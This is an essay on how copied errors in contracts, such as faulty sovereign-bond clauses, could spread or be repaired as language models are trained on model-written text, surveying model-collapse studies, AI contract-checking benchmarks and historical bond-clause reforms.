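Suppose a faulty clause passes from a model's draft into a signed contract and then into a public archive, and a developer trains the next model on that archive. Researchers have studied this kind of repeated training mainly as model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models learn from model-written text. Most of their experiments measure how much a model forgets. For copied errors, it matters more whether one wrong wording becomes more common. Either effect can occur without the other, so an error can spread among models that otherwise write as well as ever.

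### Replacing human text and adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Then they gave it each block of 64 tokens from that text and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this artificial text, used that model's output to train the one after it, and continued for nine generations.

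The researchers scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the words that follow. The first model scored 34. Later generations trained without any original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

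*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* shows how successive generations of a model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The model trained on real text already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

This design discards all the old text after every round, which nobody does with the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared it with adding each model's output to all the earlier text. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories and had each model write a new set as large as the original. Prediction errors on unseen stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added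 to the old ones. Adding stories also gave the models more to learn from, so the researchers ran a version in which the replacement set grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment used no human-written text.

For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the difference has an exact formula. If the first fit has error *c*, the error after *n* rounds is *cn* with replacement. With accumulation it is

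*c* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *c*π²/6, or about 1.64*c*. After ten rounds the errors are 10*c* and 1.55*c*. Under accumulation, the text from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training data at that point, and because the formula measures squared error, its noise counts for 1/*i*².

Later theory can look more pessimistic. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats each round of training as a step in a random walk and shows that the sample must keep growing to prevent collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) finds eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and attributes much of the disagreement to these differences. A model that stops improving has collapsed under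 some of the definitions, but not under one that requires its error to grow without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in practice, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect models to lose some rare material. The accumulation study, which Schaeffer also worked on, provides some support for this. In its test on photographs of faces, models trained on accumulating data still generated the main differences between people, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

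### Why lost variety is different from an entrenched error

Shumailov and colleagues also analyse a case in which every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and only the sample size is limited. A wording expected to occur less than once per sample will probably soon be missing from a sample, and after that no later model can learn it. Eventually only one wording remains, and the chance that it is any given wording equals that wording's share of the original data.

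If 11% of the contracts in a market contain a faulty clause, this process would have an 11% chance of making the fault universal and an 89% chance of eliminating it. The expected share of contracts with the fault stays at 11%. Chance alone therefore destroys variety without favouring errors, and it usually removes an error that only a minority of contracts contain. It would remove an unusual but correct clause just as readily, such as one that lets a licensee pass on its rights without asking.

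The process is also slow. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected time to total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. For 1,000 contracts split 60 to 40 between two wordings, a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 1,350 rounds of training before only one wording remains.

An error spreads faster and more reliably if something favours it in every round, as the settings used to generate text can. At a low temperature, for instance, a model's output contains more of the common wording than its training data did. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors grew faster when models wrote the replacement stories at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may account for some of the drift towards probable text in their results.

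Keeping the old data helps less against errors that repeat in the same direction than against random ones. Random errors from different rounds partly cancel, so their contributions shrink as 1/*i*². If every round's error points the same way, the deviations add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows slowly but has no upper limit. The bound assumes independent noise, so it doesn't cover this case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list the amplification of artefacts from earlier models as a separate phenomenon that needs its own research.

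### Does training filter out a consistent error?

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours correct text when correct and incorrect versions are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the mistakes were random, while in others a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

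When the mistakes were random, the 86-million-parameter models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution and the rest to all the wrong ones combined. A model that only copied frequencies would have assigned the correct solution 50%. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions were equally long, so the models showed no preference for the correct solution. The contrast persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters. With one false rule of a different design, the models did shift some probability toward the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements.

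When the false rule was more common than the truth in the training examples, the smallest models usually rated the false solution as more likely. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the examples used the false rule. At 70% the figure was 85%, and at 80% it was 90%. These figures measure only which of two solutions scored higher, so they do not show how often the models would write the false one. They matter most for a user who always takes a model's most likely answer.

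Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. But the distinction between random and consistent errors also applies to contracts. Typing mistakes differ from one contract to the next, so they resemble random errors. A definition missing from the same place in hundreds of bonds is a consistent error, and a model can learn the omission as easily as it learns a correct rule.

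### Checking the text before training on it

Developers often filter model-written text before they train on it, which changes the results a good deal. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier (a person or another model) accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. In linear regression, retraining improved the model at first because the verifier removed noise. Over many rounds, the model converged on what the verifier treated as correct, including any error in it, and a stricter verifier only made this happen sooner.

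Two experiments outside regression showed similar early gains. With a filter, an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds until it scored close to a model trained on 60,000. Without a filter, the same generator got much worse, and with weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds before levelling off. Its filter kept the eighth of the summaries that best matched human-written ones, but a firm checking a new clause usually has no correct answer to compare it with.

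The verifier for a contract clause might be a lawyer or a model trained on signed deals. If the verifier treats Uruguay's deposit condition as standard, it will accept drafts with the condition and may reject drafts without it. Filtering would then entrench the error while improving the text in other ways.

In a related method with no outside verifier, the model answers each question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such methods strengthen the model's existing preferences. This helps if its confident answers tend to be right, but performance eventually falls, except on small datasets. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how a frequent wrong answer earns the reward and becomes more common in the next round.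 Running code to check the answers, which has no equivalent for contracts, reduced the problem and raised one small model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.8% to 20.8%.

More data doesn't necessarily correct an error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most common answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happened to produce a wrong majority. A larger sample fixes only the second problem.

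However, a wrong majority doesn't always reinforce itself. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) looked at 76 mathematics problems for which a model's most common answer was wrong. They estimated that a training step based on majority votes still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of these problems. The step combined votes on 256 problems, and what the model learned from the others outweighed the wrong label. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share according to a single rule destroyed it.

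This result gives some hope that a model could learn from thousands of well-drafted clauses how a majority vote is supposed to work, and use that knowledge to repair a faulty clause. But Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on shared errors, such as widely held misconceptions. Copied omissions are also shared errors, so the method may not correct them.

### A model that favours common wording

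A small calculation shows how these effects could change the frequency of an error. Suppose a clause has one faulty and one sound version, and the faulty version has a share *p* of the training text. A model that favours common wording writes the faulty version with a share of

*p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ).

The exponent *b* sets how strongly the model favours the more common version. At *b* = 1, the model reproduces the frequencies it learned. If the two versions differ in a single token and the model has learned their frequencies exactly, *b* is 1 divided by the temperature, so *b* = 1.5 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.67. Nobody has measured *b* for contracts, and 1.5 is only an example.

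If an error has a 60% share, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Raising those odds to the power of 1.5 gives about 1.84, which is a share of 65%. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the share rises to 71% and then to 80%. An error that starts at 30% falls to 22% in one round. Favouring the common form removes errors that start below 50% and makes permanent those that start above it.

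Keeping human text slows this down. Suppose that in every round, half of the training text keeps the original human mix and the latest model writes the other half. The 60% error then settles at about 67% of the training text, and the model writes it in about 75% of its drafts. If only a tenth of the text keeps the original mix, the error settles at about 95% of the training text. In the Wikipedia experiment, keeping a tenth was enough to prevent most of the loss in prediction, but that is weak evidence that it would protect a correct minority wording.

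Accumulation lies between these cases. If every round adds an equal batch of model text to the archive and nobody deletes anything, the 60% error reaches 72% after nine batches and 80% after about two dozen, and continues to rise more and more slowly.

Research on other kinds of models supports the point that fresh human data can limit drift without preventing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping repeated training stable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, and finds that one kind of approximation error, truncation, is enough to make them drift away from the real data even when a fixed share of each round's data is fresh and real.

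### Two bond clauses

In the random sample of 100 recent sovereign bonds described earlier, the over-broad cross-default clause is a minority error, found in 11% of the bonds. The faulty clause on cancelling an acceleration is a majority error, found in 86%.

| Starting share | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Settles at, if half the text keeps the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
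| 11% (cross-default) | 4% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 67% |
| 86% (cancellation) | 94% | 98% | 99.8% | 92% |

On these assumptions, models would nearly eliminate the cross-default error within three rounds, far faster than lawyers have. They would also make the faulty cancellation clause almost universal. In each round, a new model trains on the output of the last one. A round takes a year or more if the text has to pass through signed contracts.

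The formula's prediction is less certain for errors whose share is close to 50%. The over-broad pari passu clause appears in 42% of the bonds, so the formula predicts a decline. But with only 100 bonds, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52%, and above 50% the formula predicts an increase. The share in a model's training data might also differ from the share in recent bonds.

### Where this simple model could be wrong

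The formula compares one faulty wording with one sound wording, but lawyers may express a sound clause in several ways. Suppose 40% of clauses use the same faulty wording, and three sound wordings have 20% each. If the model favours each wording according to its own frequency, the faulty share rises to 49% in one round and 61% in the next. A minority error can become the majority if everybody copies it exactly but drafts the sound alternatives more freely. An error that takes many forms can lose share instead.

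A model may also produce a clause because of the clause's purpose, or because later training on graded answers favoured the correct version. In these cases, each version's share of the training text would matter much less than the formula implies.

Users edit what models write, and a little editing can change the outcome. Suppose lawyers correct 5% of the faulty clauses in each round and never introduce new ones. With *b* = 1.5 and no kept human text, the cancellation error still rises from 86% to about 93%. If they correct 20%, it falls below half within five rounds and then disappears quickly, because the model now favours the sound version. The tipping point here is a correction rate of about 11%. But lawyers who think the usual wording is correct may put the faulty condition back.

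Finally, developers filter their data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes detecting model-written text to remove the effect of repeated training. This is difficult in a real collection of unlabelled documents, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier experiments on collapse provide no procedure for judging such a collection. Even a perfect detector would only restore the original mix of human-written documents, in which 86% of the bonds already contain the faulty cancellation clause. It would also discard any corrected version written by a model. To reduce the error, a filter would have to judge whether the clause works, regardless of who wrote it.

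## Can AI find the errors that lawyers copy?

The best argument against worrying about entrenchment is that models can check contracts, not just draft them. A model can cheaply read every clause of every draft, including the unmarked text that lawyers tend to skip, and compare it with hundreds of earlier contracts. If it reliably found copied errors before anybody signed, it would hardly matter that models also write some of them.

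In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) report that experts need about four hours just to check the tables in a long financial report. The researchers argue that even a tool that raises many false alarms can be useful, because inconsistencies are hard to find but easy to confirm.

### Errors planted in long documents

To test whether AI can find inconsistencies in documents, Lovering and colleagues built a collection called FIND. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 500 professional documents, such as a total that no longer matched its column or a reference to the wrong table. The researchers then asked eleven models to list every inconsistency they could find in 375 of the documents. GPT-5 did best, finding 64% of the inserted errors. Kensho, the AI company behind the study, later tested newer models, and its *Can LLMs be trusted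 to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found 76%.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

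Progress has been fast. The small GPT-5.4 mini scored 67%, slightly better than the full-sized GPT-5, and newer models probably do better still. But a sovereign bond prospectus most resembles the municipal bond disclosures, where GPT-5.5 still missed 40% of the errors.

Real errors may be harder to find than inserted ones. Lovering and colleagues tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors, and the best models found only 7% to 11% of those errors. Most of the errors were in long tables, where a model has to add up many figures. In research papers, GPT-5 found 12 of 25 errors that the authors had later corrected.

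GPT-5 also found errors that nobody had known about. It made 196 suggestions across 50 research papers, and two of the researchers judged 136 of them to be real inconsistencies. Suggestions were not always easy to confirm. The financial experts who graded GPT-5's other suggestions initially agreed with each other on only 59% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

How a model is used also affects how many errors it finds. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in scientific papers. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them with a simple prompt and 72% as part of a review system. The system helped most with faulty claims and experiments, but barely helped with small changes to numbers and formulas, where the detection rate rose from 46% to 47%. These figures are rough because they come from only 24 papers.

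### Errors planted in contracts

The largest test for contracts is CLAUSE, which Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used a model to plant flaws in real commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The five types of flaw were ambiguities, omissions, inconsistencies, misused terms and structural flaws. Each type came in two forms, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. In one example, the altered contract defines "content" as only text and images, but a later section grants the right to perform the content publicly.

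The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. When the models had to point to flaws planted in commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed between 42% and 69%, depending on the kind of flaw, and GPT-4o-mini missed 78% on average. About 80% of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged did not match a planted flaw. For flaws that conflicted with the law, no model identified the right law more than 14% of the time.

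Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better at detecting altered contracts when asked the easier question of whether a contract contained any discrepancy. It answered yes for more than 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but its accuracy was only about 48%, which implies that it also answered yes for roughly 95% of the unaltered ones. Some of those answers may have been right, because unaltered contracts can contain errors too, but a warning on nearly every contract doesn't help a lawyer decide which to reread.

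All four models were small or inexpensive, and all are now old, so the scores probably understate how well current models would find the same flaws. The test is also a poor guide to copied errors because it was meant to exclude the kind most likely to survive decades of copying. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, screened the planted flaws with instructions to reject any contradiction that was subtle or that only a legal expert would notice.

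*Thomson* (2026) describes ContractScrub, a more realistic test. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice recorded the defects already in real contracts, then inserted more. A model has to list each faulty term and its location, as a lawyer would in a last check before signing.

### What a checker needs to know

A checker can find some errors by reading the document alone, but finding others requires comparing it with other contracts, or knowing what the clause is for and what the law allows. Three clauses from sovereign bonds show the difference.

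| What the checker needs | Clause | What it would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | Governing law in Mexico's 2021 terms | New York law "will always" govern votes and amendments, but a large majority may change the governing law |
| Other contracts | Russia's alternative currency clause | Most other sovereign bonds do not let the state switch currencies "for reasons beyond its control" |
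| Purpose and law | The usual clause on cancelling an acceleration | The majority needs this power in a restructuring, when the state usually cannot cure its default |

FIND and half of CLAUSE test only the first kind of checking. On this evidence, a current model has a good chance of finding Mexico's contradiction, because it only has to connect two passages. A missing definition can be harder to find. If a cross-default clause covers "unsecured or public debt" in plain words, there is no undefined term to reveal the problem, so the checker has to know that most bonds restrict the clause to certain debts.

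A comparison would also pick out the Russian clause, even among Russia's own bonds. According to Just Money's *Sovereign Debt Architecture, Suspended* (2022), only some of them contain it, including the euro bonds due in 2027 and 2032. But the comparison would show only that the wording is unusual. A lawyer would still have to work out whether it was a mistake or a deliberate change.

People can use AI to make such comparisons faster. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* reports that experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same amount of time with an AI tool that searched for conflicting statements. The editors were looking for factual conflicts, though, and two bonds can differ without either being wrong.

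The clause on cancelling an acceleration doesn't contradict the rest of the bond, and it matches most other bonds. To see the problem, a checker must imagine a state that has run out of money and ask whether the majority could use its power then. This is the third kind of checking, and the best evidence on it comes from German employment contracts.

### Can models tell that a standard clause is wrong?

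In *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas and Matthes (2025) asked five models to classify 891 clauses as valid, unfair or void. German law makes some common clauses void, such as a general ban on employees assigning their wage claims to someone else. Lawyers had classified 112 of the clauses as void. The researchers compared three conditions: the clause alone, the clause with the full text of relevant laws and court rulings, and the clause with a list of 24 short rules that two lawyers had written from those sources.

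GPT-4o identified 27% of the void clauses unaided, 37% when given the full legal texts and 80% when given the lawyers' rules. The rules averaged 27 words each, while the court rulings averaged about 3,700. The model evidently had trouble finding the relevant point in a long ruling but could apply it once a lawyer had stated it.

This result is encouraging for finding errors that experts already know about. Scott and colleagues have described seventeen troublesome wordings in sovereign bonds, and a firm could turn each description into a rule like these. The result is less encouraging for finding errors that nobody has described. The lawyers wrote their rules by sorting the void clauses in the dataset into groups, so every void clause in the test had a rule that fitted it, which would not be true of a new kind of void clause.

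One model, DeepSeek-R1, identified 91% of the void clauses without any help. But only 19% of the clauses it flagged were void, so it must have flagged about 540 of the 891 clauses. A lawyer who had to review all of them would save little time.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a small open model for Japanese law, includes a more recent test that requires more than a verdict. The test gives language models clauses from an official model contract or its commentary and checks whether they raise the points that the lawyer-supervised drafting committee made about each clause. Claude Opus raised about 48% of them. A sensible point that the committee hadn't made would earn nothing, so this score doesn't mean that its reviews were half wrong.

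Further training on contract tasks, including 557 example reviews, raised the small Japanese model's drafting score to 0.83 out of 1 but left its review score at 0.24. The two scores measure different things and are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently get better at writing contract language without getting better at explaining what matters in it.

### Why comparison with the market lets common errors through

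Many firms would like a tool that flags departures from standard wording, since lawyers already negotiate that way. In Scott and colleagues' sample of 100 recent bonds, 86 have the faulty clause on cancelling an acceleration. A tool that flags minority wording would pass all 86 and flag the other 14, including any that Italy's drafters or others had repaired. For the over-broad cross-default clause, the same tool would flag exactly the 11 bonds that have it.

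The sixteen troublesome wordings with published frequencies appear about 860 times in the 100 bonds. Eight of them each appear in more than half of the bonds, and together these eight account for about 640 of the appearances. A tool that flags only wording found in a minority of bonds would therefore miss roughly three-quarters of the total. If, to reduce false alarms, it flagged only wording found in fewer than one bond in five, it would catch 14 of the 860.

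The result is almost the same for just the slips and the faults in new clauses. Of their 241 appearances, 185 (77%) involve wording that most bonds contain.

Comparison also becomes less useful as an error spreads. A tool can flag a faulty clause while it is new because it differs from the older ones. Once most contracts contain the error, the tool flags the sound version instead, and a lawyer who accepts the change will put the error back.

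### When the drafter and the checker share blind spots

A second model can help only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose a model revises contracts that contain 1,000 copied errors and misses 200 of them. A second model, which would also miss 20% of the original errors if it worked alone, then checks the result. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second model catches 160 of the remaining 200 errors, leaving 40, or 4% of the original total. If both models miss the same errors, the second catches none of them and all 200 remain.

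Real models' mistakes are partly correlated. Arbel and Hoffman found an average correlation of 0.54 among six models that predicted hidden contract terms. At that correlation, both models would miss about 126 of the 1,000 errors.

| Second checker | Share of errors it overlooks | Correlation with the first model | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, making the same mistakes | 20% | 1 | 200 |
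| A different model | 20% | 0.54 | 126 |
| An unrelated checker | 60% | 0 | 120 |
| An unrelated checker | 20% | 0 | 40 |

A mediocre checker can therefore be as useful as a much better one if its mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's and the better checker's are similar. In this example, a lawyer who overlooks three times as many errors as the second model still leaves slightly fewer behind, because the lawyer's mistakes are independent of the first model's. This assumption favors the lawyer, who probably learned from the same precedents and may share some of the models' assumptions. The correlation also comes from models predicting terms, and it could be higher or lower when they look for errors.

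An AI checker trained on the same text as the drafter should still notice contradictions, such as a loan agreement that gives two different limits, even if it has read thousands of flawed contracts. The shared training matters much more for standard wording, because the checker has learned to expect the clauses that the drafter has learned to write. Scott and colleagues recount that before the litigation over the pari passu clause, practitioners treated it as harmless and not worth deleting. A drafter and a checker trained on those practitioners' writing would probably both have left it in.

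A model's training data may include articles that criticise a clause as well as contracts that repeat it. Asking the model to look for problems may bring up that criticism when asking it to draft would not. The German rules had a similar effect, since they gave the model information that it couldn't get from the clauses themselves. If no one has written about a flaw, the second model has only the same contracts to draw on.

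### From finding an error to repairing it

Repairing an error can be harder than finding it. Kensho points out that an inconsistency usually has several plausible corrections, and that choosing the right one requires information from outside the document. If a loan agreement states one limit in words and another in figures, a checker can see the conflict, but only the parties know which limit they agreed on.

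When a clause is void, the checker at least has a legal standard to work towards. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) tested how well five models could make faulty clauses valid while changing their meaning as little as possible. The four reasoning models made better repairs than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, but were less precise at identifying which clauses were faulty. GPT-5 also rewrote far more than necessary, while Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp made repairs of similar legal quality with fewer unnecessary changes.

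The unnecessary changes matter because any edit can introduce a new error. Mexico's lawyers dropped the reference to a definition while repairing the pari passu clause, and a model that rewrites whole clauses could make the same kind of mistake in many contracts at once.

Repairing a clause that was never faulty carries the same risk. In a companion study, *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, Wardas (2026) found that models became less accurate as they spent more effort on reasoning, because they read too much into ambiguous terms and judged sound clauses to be faulty. GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clauses and false alarms. The lawyers' labels involve judgement, especially for clauses that are unfair but not void, so some of the models' objections may have been reasonable. Even so, newer models with higher scores on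 general tests will not necessarily be better at this task.

A correct warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. The young lawyer who was too afraid to act on an expert's warning might have been just as afraid to act on one from software, and a state's lawyers have no reason to remove wording that favours their client.

Holdout creditors, however, have a strong incentive to use such tools. A fund that buys distressed bonds can run the same check on contracts signed years ago, and Scott and colleagues note that most courts read commercial contracts literally. Drafters can correct errors only in new bonds, so easier detection could lead to more disputes over bonds that investors already hold.

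## What would interrupt the spread of errors?

A copied error stops spreading if somebody notices it, gains from repairing it, and can count on others to make the same repair. Most remedies help with only one or two of these conditions. Lawyers and officials have tried several remedies on contracts, but most ideas for cleaning up training data are still proposals.

### How sovereign bonds got a new voting rule

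From 2003, new bonds under New York law moved from unanimity clauses to collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders change the payment terms. In *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, Gelpern and Gulati traced the change through more than 100 interviews. They believe they spoke to over half of the people directly involved.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1996 | A working party of officials from the G-10, a group of rich countries, recommends majority voting |
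| 1997–2001 | Kazakhstan, Bulgaria, Egypt, Lebanon and Qatar use it in New York-law bonds, and hardly anybody notices |
| November 2001 | The IMF proposes a bankruptcy procedure for states |
| September 2002 | A G-10 group publishes model clauses written by leading lawyers |
| February 2003 | Mexico issues bonds that 75% of holders can amend |
| April 2003 | Brazil and Uruguay follow |
| February 2006 | Nearly all new New York-law bonds have the clause |

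Officials had therefore noticed the problem almost seven years before the market changed, but investors saw no reason to fix it. They told the 1996 working party that they liked bonds that were hard to restructure. Some later wanted extra interest for accepting the clause, although they already held billions of dollars of English-law bonds that contained it. No investor told Gelpern and Gulati that they read the underlying contracts.

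The motive came from the threat of an international bankruptcy law. In 2001 Paul O'Neill, the new US Treasury Secretary, learned during work on Argentina's debts that negative pledge clauses could obstruct a restructuring. He called for the law, and the IMF drew up a plan. Investors and borrowing states disliked the plan so much that collective action clauses began to look attractive. Only three of the people interviewed thought the market might have adopted the clauses without this threat.

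A government still had to go first and risk paying more to borrow. Mexico did so with a good credit rating, and its finance ministry chose a modest version of the clause. The most critical analyst put the extra cost at less than a quarter of a percentage point, and Mexico says there was none. Within months, traders had stopped asking whether a bond contained the clause. The US Treasury also kept calling other governments to encourage them to follow.

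An earlier study by Choi and Gulati credited the busiest law firms with leading the change. But according to Gelpern and Gulati, Mexico's lawyers took no definite position until the ministry had decided. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the firms could have helped spread a clause they had not promoted at first.

The five states that used majority voting between 1997 and 2001 provide a comparison. Their clause worked much like Mexico's, but no government promoted it and no large issuer followed. This suggests that publishing a better text is not enough. The comparison is rough, because these states were smaller borrowers that sold their bonds privately in Europe. It is also unclear whether they chose the clause deliberately. Two researchers at Australia's central bank thought that lawyers in London had copied an English form and changed only the governing law. Lawyers who worked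 on the deals later insisted that the choice was deliberate, though they would have had reason to say so either way. The banker who reportedly led the effort for Kazakhstan could not remember the clause.

Few participants thought the clauses themselves mattered much. Most said they were probably good, but nobody thought they would have made Argentina's restructuring much quicker or smoother. Mexico adopted them to end a debate that was unsettling the market, and Brazil to please investors and the governments behind its IMF loans. The clauses may still be useful. After its 2003 restructuring, Uruguay's team estimated that voting separately on each bond would have raised participation by a few percentage points, and that pooling the votes would have raised it by up to ten.

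The reform is good evidence that coordination can make a change safe for others to adopt, but much weaker evidence that a coordinated market will choose good wording. The Mexican text became the standard so quickly that one of Mexico's bankers regretted not asking for more protections. Brazil started with an 85% threshold and later adopted Mexico's 75%. The faulty condition on cancelling an acceleration spread with the new clauses, and nobody has organised a campaign against it. The October 2014 meetings on the pari passu clause, like the reform, followed a shock, so both coordinated changes required much more pressure than an obscure drafting error is likely to produce.

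### Forms maintained by trade associations

An association can revise its standard form without waiting for a crisis. In the grain association that Bernstein describes, arbitrators report unclear rules to the rules committee. The association notices a problem, has a reason to fix it, and distributes the correction.

Drahozal (2023), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, considers whether organisations that supply contract wording avoid clauses whose meaning nobody can recover. Many of these suppliers are non-profits, and they often specialise in a few terms or write the standard form for an industry. This should help them remember what a clause means and revise it after a bad ruling. But they may depend on volunteers and votes, which can make them slow. The UN issued its model arbitration rules in 1976 and did not revise them until 2010.

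Arbitration clauses are a test of this theory. Bodies such as the American Arbitration Association publish short model clauses that send "any controversy or claim" under a contract to private arbitrators. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Drahozal reports on 86 international supply contracts with arbitration clauses. Only five took their wording on which disputes are covered from a model clause. The 86 contracts contained at least 70 different versions of this wording, and the most common appeared in just four. Keeping a model clause free of errors does little good if lawyers rewrite it in every deal.

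Other contracts name an institution that no longer does the work they assign to it. A study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found three credit card contracts that named the National Arbitration Forum as the only arbitration administrator. The forum had stopped handling consumer cases more than five years earlier.

Courts do not necessarily follow good records of what a text was meant to do, either. Most sets of arbitration rules let arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction over a case. The drafting history of the UN rules makes clear that this was meant to let arbitrators continue with a case when one side objects, while courts kept the final say on jurisdiction. US courts have mostly read similar wording as giving arbitrators the final say. They applied this reading first to one institution's rules and then to others, and no institution had revised its rules in response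 by the time of the draft.

The drafters in this example may have wanted the broader meaning. The American Arbitration Association added the provision to its commercial rules in 1999, after a Supreme Court decision on the subject. US law also strongly favours arbitration, so the judges may have been following that policy more than the provision's wording. Still, the example gives some reason to doubt that writing down a clause's purpose will stop courts from misreading it.

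### Should courts overlook small differences in wording?

Judges could make copied errors less harmful even if drafters never fixed them. Most of the debate over how courts should read contracts is about what evidence courts may use. According to *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts* (2017), textualists believe that most parties want a court to consider only the written contract, while contextualists believe that most parties want a court to consider all the relevant circumstances.

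Neither textualist nor contextualist interpretation works well for copied wording. A textualist judge may give weight to a phrase that nobody chose for a reason. A contextualist judge may find nothing beyond the text to consider because, as Coyle and Weidemaier note, drafts and negotiations often contain little evidence about minor variations in boilerplate. Choi and colleagues ask whether the state could prevent such problems in advance. They would also have judges ignore small variations in clauses that have lost their meaning, but Bernstein doubts that judges could reliably identify those clauses.

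American courts already do something similar with arbitration clauses. Many judges classify them as "broad" or "narrow" and largely ignore other differences in wording. This avoids some arbitrary results, such as those in a group of cases where a federal appeals court decided that disputes "arising under" a contract did not include claims for wrongs like negligence. Most other courts rejected that reading. Drahozal thinks the simpler approach may be the best one available when wording is so inconsistent. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, objected in 2009 that courts should not use the label "broad" to send disputes to arbitration when the parties had plainly excluded them.

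Interpreting a clause according to its purpose would help most when everyone agrees on the purpose. In Uruguay's bonds, this could resolve the ambiguity of "cured, remedied or waived", but it could hardly fix the explicit deposit condition. It would help less with the pari passu clause, because its purpose is disputed.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts use language models to predict what the parties would have written on a point that their contract omits. Each side could contest the prediction like any other evidence, and parties could name a model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause. If a bond's cross-default clause lacked the usual definition, a model would probably predict it, because most bonds include it, and applying that definition would neutralise the error. But a judge might see no gap to fill, since the clause already covers "unsecured or public debt" in plain words. The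 method also could not correct an error that most contracts share, because the model would predict the faulty wording.

These interpretive remedies don't help anyone notice an error before a dispute, and they may reduce the motive to repair it, since bad drafting has milder consequences when courts are forgiving. Their main advantage is that they also apply to existing contracts.

### Templates that record their reasons

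Drafters are often afraid to delete a clause because they don't know what it is for. In interviews about the 2003 reform, Gelpern and Gulati found that this worried lawyers more than the price did. The lawyers assumed every standard clause was there for a reason, and wanted to know what protection they would lose by removing it.

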